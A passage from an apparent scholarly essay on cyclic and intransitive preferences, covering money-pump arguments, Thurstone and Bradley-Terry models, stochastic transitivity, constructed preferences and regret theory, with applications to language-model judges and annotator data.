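| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| Strawberry for vanilla | 0 | 2 | 1 | less |
| That, and chocolate for strawberry | 0 | 1 | 2 | less |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | less |

Jones prefers each row to the one above it, but the last row is the same as the first with less money. Each deal replaces one pint with a pint she prefers, so accepting it is better for her whatever she does about the other two. Foresight doesn't help, because accepting is still better even if she knows she will accept the other deals.

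Dougherty acknowledges two limits to the argument. First, Jones's preferences between flavours must not depend on how much ice cream she already has. The argument therefore does not apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic for a single pint but not for two or more. It also does not apply to Mr. S, who cannot hold three jobs at once and trade them separately. Second, the choices must be causally independent. If refusing the first deal would cause Jones to refuse the others, she should compare refusing everything with accepting everything, and refuse. The upfront pump has neither limit, so it is the better general argument against strict cycles.

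### Resolve and memory

Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent can adopt a plan and stick to it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of this as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present and future selves, and raises the problem of whether people are psychologically capable of it. In the upfront pump, a resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A. This works only if she refuses C at the end, even though she prefers it to A.

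*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers C when she refuses it, she acts against everything she cares about at that moment. Her plan made sense as a way to avoid paying a dollar, but by then she can no longer lose the dollar and is only choosing between A and C. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she avoids exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, and the money-pump argument has succeeded.

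A harder case is an agent who values keeping to her plans. Her last choice is between A with the plan kept and C with the plan broken, and she may prefer the first without having cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which leaves people free to care about anything. Like Broome, he has to limit how finely an agent may describe the outcomes. But many people value keeping their resolutions, or hate being cheated, and the money pump alone does not show that they are wrong to do so.

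Rabinowicz took a more moderate position in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He agreed that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argued that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute. This is not enough for the money-pump argument to succeed, because if rationality merely permits resolve, an agent with cyclic preferences can rationally keep her money, and her preferences don't force her to act irrationally.

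On Gustafsson's argument, it is rational for an agent to buy A back at trade 3 even if she remembers that she started with it. The argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. At trade 3 she can no longer have A for nothing, and refusing would leave her with B, which she likes less than having A and being a dollar poorer. Memory is even less useful in the upfront pump, because she pays at the first offer, before there are any trades to remember. She could refuse only if she trusted herself to remember her plan later and stick to it, which is McClennen's proposal.

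Critics also object that money-pump arguments would make even preferring more money to less irrational. Suppose a trader makes someone an endless series of offers, each giving her more money, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she accepts every one. If she prefers more money to less, she seems bound to accept them all and lose money. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer, because if she foresaw doing so she would refuse the first. But she misses out on some money wherever she stops, so he treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a gain.

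### Indifference

All these pumps require a strict cycle. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, her preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, and she has no reason to swap A for C at the end of the upfront pump. The reasoning that led her to pay the dollar starts from that swap, so it fails here.

In 2010 Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases. Instead of trading the options themselves, the agent trades three gambles, whose results depend on which of three events happens:

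| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A | B | C |
| Gamble Y | B | C | A |
| Gamble Z | C | A | B |

X gives her something better than Y in events 1 and 2, and something equally good in event 3. A dominance principle requires her to prefer X to Y, because X is never worse and sometimes better. For the same reason, she should prefer Y to Z, and Z to X. These preferences form a strict cycle, which the trader can exploit in the usual way.

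Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle but sees two problems in applying it. The events must have some chance of happening, and whether they do depends on the agent's own beliefs, which the trader can't choose. Mongin discusses an agent with only one strict preference, like the taster of sugared coffee. Each of her preferences between gambles rests on a single event, so the cycle breaks if she considers any one event impossible. The agent in the table is easier to exploit because each of her preferences rests on two events, so the cycle breaks only if she considers two of the three impossible.

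Her preferences may also depend on which event happens. Mongin imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for the following year. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, equally horrendous. He will prefer a higher peak only if he is in fair shape and the difference in height is large. With these events, he has just one strict preference among the gambles, and one preference can't make a cycle. Basing the gambles on a roulette wheel instead does not help, since he remains uncertain about his fitness whatever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but limited in scope.

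Gustafsson's 2022 book also gives an argument that doesn't use gambles. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, a small charge on A should make her prefer C. She would still prefer A with that charge to B, and B to C, so she has a strict cycle. But the claim that a small charge breaks indifference is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain so if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like a gap in the agent's preferences, and that a different money pump works against agents with such gaps.

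### Gaps

An agent who can't rank A and B has no preference for trading one for the other. If she has A, a trader could offer her B for it, and then offer her A minus a dollar for B. Her preferences allow both swaps, and if she makes both, she loses a dollar. But she can avoid that loss by refusing the first swap or by keeping B after it. Showing that incomplete preferences are irrational therefore requires a separate argument.

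Gustafsson's version in *Money-Pump Arguments* starts with an agent who holds A and cannot rank it against B, even when a dollar or two is subtracted from one of them. She is offered A less a dollar, then A less two dollars, then B, and accepting any offer ends the sequence. If she refuses all three, she chooses between B less a dollar and A. She might choose either, so at the third step she should accept B, because refusing it might leave her with something worse and could not lead to anything she prefers. At the second step, she therefore faces a choice between A less two dollars and B, which she cannot rank, so she might choose either. At the first step, then, she should accept A less a dollar for the same reason she should accept B at the third.

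Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for this argument, compared with six for the one against strict cycles. It is also more vulnerable to the objection that an agent can stick to a plan. If she plans to keep A, and departs from the plan only if she prefers to, she never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from such a plan, and argues that she needs the precaution of paying a dollar even if she is certain that she would keep to it. He acknowledges that this may seem puzzling. An agent who knows that she will end up with A has little reason to pay in case she doesn't.

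### One choice among three

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the trades were unnecessary. If the department head offers Mr. S all three jobs at once, he will prefer another job to whichever one he picks, and neither foresight nor resolve changes that. Davidson and colleagues began with a similar argument.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice cannot display a cycle. If Mr. S picks one of three jobs, that job is the one he most prefers, and he could contradict this only by choosing again later. Her objection assumes that choices determine preferences, a view she attributes to Davidson and colleagues. But they call it generally more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions and particular choices as only evidence of them. On that account, Mr. S can have all three preferences before he picks anything.

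Levy (2014) makes a better objection in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, which is that what someone prefers between two options does not determine what she prefers when a third is available. Maurice, who would choose the mountains over home to avoid being a coward, can happily choose Rome when all three are on offer, because visiting Rome seems cultured. Levy notes that the single-choice argument needs something like Sen's property α, the rule that removing other options does not change what a person chooses. That rule is also a disputed constraint on preferences.

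Levy concludes that the money pump argument fails whether or not the trades happen over time. He was writing before the upfront pump, in which the agent never has to choose directly among A, B and C, so his point about three-way choices doesn't apply to it. But the upfront pump relies on a similar assumption, decision-tree separability. Under the assumption about three-way choices, the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third option on the menu, and under separability it doesn't depend on an option that was available earlier.

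### What success would establish

If the argument succeeds against strict cycles, Mr. S is irrational as long as he holds all three preferences at once. He should give up at least one, but the pump does not show which, because a trader could exploit him starting from any of the three jobs. His choices alone do not prove that he holds all three at once. Davidson and colleagues would reconsider their verdict if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices.

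It doesn't follow from the argument that people with cyclic preferences will lose money, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that being free of such preferences is useful. The argument also depends on the preferences being real, since only someone who actually prefers each job to the next can be exploited this way.

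## The view that violations are errors around a stable order

People can give cyclic answers without having cyclic preferences. A judge may misread an option, misremember what she decided or press the wrong button. On this view, she ranks the options in a stable order, and each of her answers has some chance of departing from it by mistake. Her preferences are therefore transitive even when her answers are not, and any cycle in her answers contains at least one error.

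The view is an empirical claim about a particular judge, and it predicts how often she will contradict herself. It does not explain why preferences should have an order.

### Two models of a noisy judge

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always pick the same one. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes on her fluctuates. On each occasion, she picks the specimen that seems better at that moment. Let S_A and S_B be the values of the impressions that A and B make most often, σ_A and σ_B the spread of those impressions, and r the correlation between their fluctuations. Then

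S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of verdicts for A. The simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation. With the spread as the unit of measurement, it gives

P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A specimen that is one unit better wins 76 per cent of the time, and one that is two units better wins 92 per cent of the time.

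Thurstone knew that the correlation might not be zero. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens, while a very fine specimen may make the one beside it look worse. He did not count the normal curve as an assumption for a single observer, because he defined the scale so that her impressions would follow it. He did count it as an assumption for a group, and he thought it safe only if prejudices about particular features of the specimens did not split the group.

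The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had already devised it for chess. Each option has a positive worth π, and

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

This is the log-odds model introduced earlier, with each score equal to the logarithm of π. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 91 per cent from the same odds. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

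Both models assume that an option has the same score whatever it is compared with. Bradley's method of estimating the scores also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which may be false when one person makes several of them. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced the judgments involving that product.

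Fitting such a model can reverse the order found in a direct comparison. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) applies Thurstone's model to 303 Viennese students' choices among six foreign universities. The students preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona by 144 to 134, with 25 undecided. Yet Barcelona received a slightly higher score, 0.333 against 0.325, because the scores also depend on how each university did against the other four. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the narrow majority for St. Gallen counts as noise under the model.

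Whether a judgment against the usual order is an error depends on what it is meant to report. When Thurstone's observer picks the specimen she usually likes less, it looks better to her on that occasion, so her judgment correctly reports her impression. It is an error only if it is meant to report her usual ranking, or which specimen is better by some standard.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

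If verdicts vary, researchers need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. There are three common ones. Each begins with a judge who picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.
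- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) places the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models in the strong class, which is a subset of the moderate class, itself a subset of the weak class. The strong condition makes sense if only the distance between two scores matters, because when B's score lies between those of A and C, A and C are at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair.

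But some pairs are harder to compare than others. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and storage may be hard to compare even if one is clearly worth more to the buyer. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes models in which a judge's reliability depends on the difference in value divided by the difficulty of the comparison. If difficulty can vary freely from pair to pair, only weak stochastic transitivity has to hold. If difficulty behaves like a distance, so that the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C, moderate stochastic transitivity holds too. A judge with a stable order can therefore still violate strong stochastic transitivity.

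This freedom makes the order less useful for prediction. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the strong condition is enough to estimate verdict probabilities well when there are many options, but the moderate and weak conditions are not.

Even the weak condition can fail without cyclic preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) discusses someone who picks a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. She always prefers Rome with an extra dollar to Rome without it, but picks Rome with the dollar over Paris only half the time. Because she picks Rome over Paris at least half the time, and Paris over Rome with the dollar at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick Rome over Rome with the dollar at least half the time, but she never does. Like the choice between the legal and musical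 careers, this is consistent with a partial order in which she picks at random between options that the order doesn't rank.

### Changing orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), tell the story of Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two possible places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Jim suspects that her preferences are cyclic. In fact, she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught:

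| Day | Her order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each column has the same two-thirds majority that Jim noticed. The probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her order is transitive every day and she never makes an error. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, held here by one person on different days.

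The triangle inequality avoids this false alarm. It requires that

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any ranking of the three options agrees with either one or two of these verdicts, because agreeing with all three would be a cycle and agreeing with none would be the opposite cycle. If every verdict comes from some ranking, the sum must lie between 1 and 2, however often the ranking changes. Jim's adviser has a sum of exactly 2. Someone who always followed the cycle would have a sum of 3.

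Jim compares her with another student's adviser, who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C 70 per cent of the time. These choices look more orderly and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. The rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and a mixture of rankings allows at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that if either adviser is irrational, it is the other student's.

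Their model allows no errors, however. Birnbaum gives an example with the same probabilities in which the judge always has the order ABC but errs 10 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 per cent on A and C. If a judge has a single order and her error rates are below one half, her choices always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but may violate the triangle inequality. Changing orders without error may violate weak stochastic transitivity, but they always satisfy the triangle inequality.

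Passing both tests does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive. Suppose that a third of the time a judge prefers A over B, B over C and C over A, a third of the time she holds the opposite cycle, and a third of the time she holds the order ABC. She then picks A over B and B over C two-thirds of the time each, and C over A one-third of the time. She passes both tests, even though her preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time. The probabilities for separate pairs are not enough to establish transitivity, so researchers also have to look at which verdicts occur together.

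### How many cycles error produces

Suppose a judge's true order is ABC, and she independently gets each of the three verdicts wrong with probability e. A cycle can appear in two ways:

- She errs only on A and C. This has probability e(1−e)² and gives A over B, B over C and C over A.
- She errs on both of the other pairs but not on A and C. This has probability e²(1−e) and gives the opposite cycle.

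The total is e(1−e) × [(1−e) + e], which equals e(1−e). The same assumptions give the chance that all ten verdicts on five options fit some ranking, if one adds up the probabilities of the 120 possible rankings:

| Error rate | Cycle among three options | No cycle among five options |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 74% |
| 10% | 9% | 55% |
| 20% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% (coin-flipping) | 25% | 12% |

The last figure is the 120 rankings out of 1,024 patterns mentioned earlier. K options give K(K−1)/2 pairs and 2^(K(K−1)/2) patterns of forced verdicts.

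A judge who is right nine times in ten produces at least one cycle in almost half of all sets of five items. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates between 4.7 and 15.3 per cent for three language-model judges. If those rates are shares of all triples, error rates of about 5 to 19 per cent would be enough to explain them.

The formula is only a baseline, because errors are rarely equally likely on every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who is 90 per cent reliable on A versus B and on B versus C is almost 99 per cent reliable on A versus C, and produces cycles about 2 per cent of the time. Birnbaum's judge, who finds A versus C the hardest pair, produces cycles 25 per cent of the time, the same rate as choosing at random.

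Almost all of her cycles run in the same direction, 24.3 per cent against 0.7 per cent. Unequal errors can produce such an imbalance, though some researchers have taken it as evidence of cyclic preferences. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that the Bradley–Terry model predicts both directions to be equally common. An imbalance is therefore evidence against that model, but not against a stable order.

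Changing orders can produce cycles more often than coin-flipping. If Jim asks his adviser about each pair on a different, randomly chosen day, each verdict has a two-thirds chance of fitting the cycle he suspects. All three verdicts fit that cycle with probability 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27, so he finds a cycle with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for coin-flipping.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of the number of errors. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 by size, with one exception. If she puts 0 above 2, there is one cycle of three numbers. If she puts 0 above 101, there are 100 such cycles, one for each number in between. Reversing a single verdict restores the order in both cases.

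### What repetition can reveal

Researchers can measure error without assuming transitivity by asking the same question twice. If a judge's true preference stays the same, her two answers differ only when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2e(1−e), where e is the error rate. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) uses this to estimate a separate error rate for each pair. For example, if judges reverse their answers to a pair 32 per cent of the time, the estimated error rate is 20 per cent.

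If a judge has a stable order and makes independent errors at the same rate on every pair, cycles should be exactly half as common as reversals. A judge who reverses 18 per cent of her answers should produce cycles in 9 per cent of triples. If she produces many more, her errors are unequal or not independent, or she has no single transitive order.

Repeating each comparison also helps distinguish the two explanations. If a judge has a stable order and errs 10 per cent of the time, using the majority of five answers for each pair lowers the chance of a cycle from 9 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If her true preferences form a cycle, it raises the chance that her verdicts show one from 73 to 97 per cent.

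Majorities would mislead Jim's adviser, because collecting more answers from different days makes the cycle more certain. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore compare whole patterns of verdicts within a session, assuming that true preferences stay fixed that long. With a 10 per cent error rate, someone with a stable order gives the same cycle twice less than 1 per cent of the time, while someone with truly cyclic preferences does so about 53 per cent of the time. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) reports that 26 of 100 people gave the same cycle twice for one set of gambles.

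The method can't support every claim of a hidden order. Regenwetter and colleagues object that people often pick each option about half the time, and that a theory that allows error rates near 50 per cent is unsatisfying. At exactly 50 per cent, a judge's answers are equally likely whichever option she prefers, so repeating the question can't reveal her preference.

Estimating error rates from repeated choices also requires the errors to be independent. If a judge remembers her first answer and repeats it, researchers will underestimate her error rate and may mistake a slip for a lasting preference. In their experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues mixed in other gambles and waited several rounds before repeating a pair. Repeated calls to a language model are not independent evidence if the same bias affects all of them.

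Suppose a judge has such strong position bias that it always picks the first option. If it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, it produces the same cycle every time it answers the questions. If it always sees the options in the order of a fixed list, it produces a perfect ranking that matches the list. In both cases it never reverses an answer, so the estimated error rate is zero.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such shared biases matter in practice. The language model Mistral-7B produced no cycle in about 95 per cent of sampled sets of five summaries. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, that would imply an error rate below 1 per cent, and two judgments of the same pair would disagree less than 2 per cent of the time. But swapping the order of the two summaries changed the model's verdict in about 40 per cent of pairs.

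Randomising the order of the options makes position bias vary between calls, so it can average out like other noise. Randomising does not remove a bias towards longer answers, because an answer is equally long in either position. A judge with this bias that is asked to pick the more accurate answer may give transitive and perfectly repeatable verdicts that rank the answers by length instead.

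## The view that preferences are formed in the asking and need not be ordered

A verdict can be called an error only if it departs from some order, and for many comparisons a judge may have no order until someone asks. A person who has never weighed cleaner air against a faster computer has to work out which she prefers, and the question affects which considerations come to mind. If she answers three such questions and her answers form a cycle, each may correctly report what she preferred when she gave it.

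### Building an answer

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviews the research behind this idea in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), which begins with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. A noisy judge with a stable order resembles the first umpire. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. In his view, people do not read such preferences off a "master list".

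People choose between two options by whatever method gets them to an answer. They may ignore the features that the options share, decide by the most important feature, or look for a way to describe the options that makes one better in every respect. Shared features and striking contrasts differ from pair to pair, so people can judge different pairs on different grounds.

Even a fixed method can produce a cycle. Suppose a tenant can't say how much rent a shorter commute is worth, so she compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of rent, commute and light. From best to worst, her three flats rank A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on commute; and C, A, B on light. These are the same three orders that Jim's adviser held on different days. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She would give the same answers tomorrow, and each one follows her method correctly.

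In studies from 1975, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options until they were equally attractive. The options included baseball players described by batting average and home runs, and typists described by speed and accuracy. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had matched. If the matches were real ties and the choices merely noisy, the choices should have split evenly. Instead, people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important feature. A defender of stable orders can reply that one method is biased, but then has to explain which. Experiments in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other raise the same difficulty.

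Even if people construct their preferences, it remains open whether they should construct transitive ones. Slovic and two colleagues advised economists who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air to be "architects" of values, not "archaeologists". They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, which combines an option's scores on several dimensions into one number and so produces a transitive order. Slovic also suggests that the axioms of utility theory can become reasons for a choice once someone points out that they apply. If the tenant learned that her choices run in a circle, she might decide how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to her. Her preferences would then be transitive, but her earlier answers would still have accurately reported the preferences she had at the time.

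### Answers without preferences

An unstable answer may also report nothing at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | How it arises | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | The answer changes when the same item comes back later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
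| Constructed preference | She forms a preference from whatever stands out | The answer changes with wording that leaves the meaning alone | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | She is careless or misunderstands the task | The answer changes when the options swap places | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | She reports a real attitude | The answer survives these checks | Use it for training |

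They also propose comparing an annotator's answers to different items that concern the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since each annotator may apply her own reading consistently.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model responses, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled attitude. One annotator rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Someone also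 gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

Repeating the item could not separate these cases, because the rating changed in all of them. The researchers classified them by interpreting the content and judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. Someone who believes preferences have a stable order could treat 87 and 54 as two noisy readings of a value around 70.

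Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency is systematic. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. These results are evidence against the view that errors simply cancel out. They are weaker evidence that people construct their ratings, because an annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. High ratings may therefore explain the consistency.

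The effect of wording is better evidence. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. She may have accurately reported how each request struck her. But if the two requests are equally dangerous and the ratings are meant to measure danger, at least one rating is wrong. If preferences are formed in the asking, they can be inconsistent without being mistaken, but this does not excuse inconsistent answers about a standard that does not depend on the annotator.

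Ghafouri and colleagues would keep some unstable answers. They accept that if an annotator picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. However, they warn that constructed preferences do not carry over cleanly to new contexts. Even an accurate report of a constructed preference is therefore less useful as data, since judgments on A and B and on B and C may not help much in predicting the judgment on A and C.

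### Regret

A person can also know exactly what she cares about and still have cyclic preferences, if what she cares about depends on the comparison. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed regret theory, in which the value of a result depends partly on what the rejected option would have given her. Winning $20 is less satisfying to someone who turned down a gamble that would have paid $30.

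Imagine three gambles on the colour of a card, with each colour equally likely:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Gamble C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Every gamble pays $20 on average, but a chooser who minds one large miss more than two misses half its size can still have a strict preference. Suppose her regret is the sum of the squares of each amount she misses. If she takes A over B, she misses $10 on red and $10 on blue, for a total regret of 200. If she takes B, she misses $20 on green, for a regret of 400, so she prefers A. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A.

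In general, a simple version of the theory says that she prefers A to B when

Σ p_i × Q(a_i − b_i) > 0

Here p_i is the probability of event i, and a_i and b_i are the values of what A and B pay in that event. Q(x) grows faster than x for positive x, and Q(−x) = −Q(x). If Q(x) were x, the formula would compare averages and could not produce a cycle.

The chooser in the example knows the prizes and the probabilities, and she has correctly predicted how she would feel. Learning that her preferences are cyclic would not show her a mistake in any of the three calculations. She could reject those calculations only by deciding that regret should not count, or should count differently.

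A trader can exploit her less than her cyclic preferences suggest. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to choices among more than two options and showed that such a person does not trade in an endless cycle until she is bankrupt. The example suggests why. Each gamble beats one of the other two and loses to the other by the same margin, so if she gives both alternatives equal weight when all three are available, she is indifferent among them. This does not protect her from every loss. Gustafsson would also object that an option she can no longer reach should not affect her choice, but regret is often about such options.

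The same cycle can arise without the uncertainty of a card draw, when an annotator compares finished answers. If the columns are marks for accuracy, clarity and tone, an annotator who gives large gaps more than proportional weight would produce it.

### Polite guests and informative menus

In the economist Amartya Sen's examples, a person's choice depends on which options are offered. A guest likes cake but considers it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. Offered a large one as well, she takes the medium one. Her manners explain both choices, but together the choices violate property α, because she chooses the medium slice from all three but not when the large one is removed.

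She chooses the small slice over the medium, the medium over the large, and the small over the large, so her pairwise choices give the transitive ranking small, medium, large. Someone using that ranking to predict her choice from all three would wrongly expect her to take the small slice. Pairwise judgments can therefore satisfy asymmetry and transitivity without showing what a person would choose from a larger menu.

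In other cases people learn something about the options from the menu itself. Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them probably has a good cook. Suppose steak is worth 10 to him from a good cook and 2 from a bad one, while chicken is always worth 7. If he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the cook is good, steak is worth 5.2 on average, so he orders chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises his estimate to 90 per cent, steak is worth 9.2 on average, so he orders steak.

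The two examples differ in what happens when the extra option disappears. If someone else takes the large slice, the guest goes back to choosing the small one. If the waiter announces that the frog's legs have sold out, the diner should still order steak, because he has learned about the cook. Without that information, he would have chosen chicken from the same two dishes.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices are consistent given her rule of politeness, but they would be inconsistent if she only wanted as much cake as possible.

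### What counts as the same option

The obvious reply is that these examples leave out something the chooser cares about. For the guest, taking a medium slice and taking the largest slice on the plate are different acts, even when the slice is the same. With this added to the descriptions, a single ranking explains both of her choices:

1. The medium slice when it is not the largest
2. The small slice when it is not the largest
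3. The medium slice when it is the largest

Similarly, if "$20 after turning down $30" and "$20 after turning down $10" count as different outcomes, the regretful chooser's preferences no longer form a cycle.

*Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) quotes Sen calling descriptions that change with the menu "quite hopeless" for testing consistency between menus. If every option gets a new description whenever the menu changes, no option appears on two menus, so no choice can violate the condition. The guest's ranking avoids this problem only because the small slice keeps its description on both menus.

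Hudík observes in *When x Becomes xү* that choice theorists have no systematic way to decide when an option remains the same as the menu changes, and rely on intuition. Broome offers one answer by limiting how options can be redescribed. He calls a difference that makes it rational to prefer one option to another a justifier, and holds that rationality requires indifference where there is none.

Filipović tests this with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. He could remove the cycle by describing the Fiat shares differently for each alternative, but by his own objective he has no justifier for doing so, since the alternative does not affect the return on Fiat shares. His preferences therefore remain cyclic.

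Other cases are harder. In Filipović's variation on Maurice's story, Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that counts. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings as different, which was the original question. And if feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not. Regret raises the same problem, because the chooser's cycle disappears if regret is a justifier and remains if it is not, and the formula does not determine whether it is.

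*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* offers another reply to Broome, arguing that standard decision theory presupposes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. This defends the theory, but anyone who checks recorded choices must still find out what was relevant.

One can also state the norm first and then test for consistency. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer Sen with a concept of rationality conditional on norms. In the cake example, the norm excludes the largest slice, and the guest should then take the best of what remains. This is the small slice from the menu of two and the medium slice from the menu of three, as she chose. If she prefers more cake, she would still fail the test by taking the small slice from all three.

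Filipović prefers to give up fine-grained descriptions and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. It could then apply to Herb, who has a single objective, but not to Maurice. But someone would have to decide which domain a choice belongs to before calling a cycle irrational.

### Asymmetry within one judgment

Preferences can form cycles or change with the menu and still be asymmetric within a single considered judgment. In the regret formula, swapping A and B reverses the sign of the sum, so the sum cannot be positive in both orders. The tenant cannot find that each of two flats beats the other on two of her three criteria, and the third umpire cannot call the same pitch both a ball and a strike.

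A single judgment is defined by more than its pair of options. Jullien describes Mike, a dinner guest who, like Erna, leaves the last apple but would accept it if the host handed it to him. In both cases he chooses between an apple and nothing, so a record of the options alone would show him preferring each to the other. This does not violate asymmetry, because he is answering a different question each time. Like the law of non-contradiction, asymmetry applies only while the question and the circumstances that matter to the judge stay the same.

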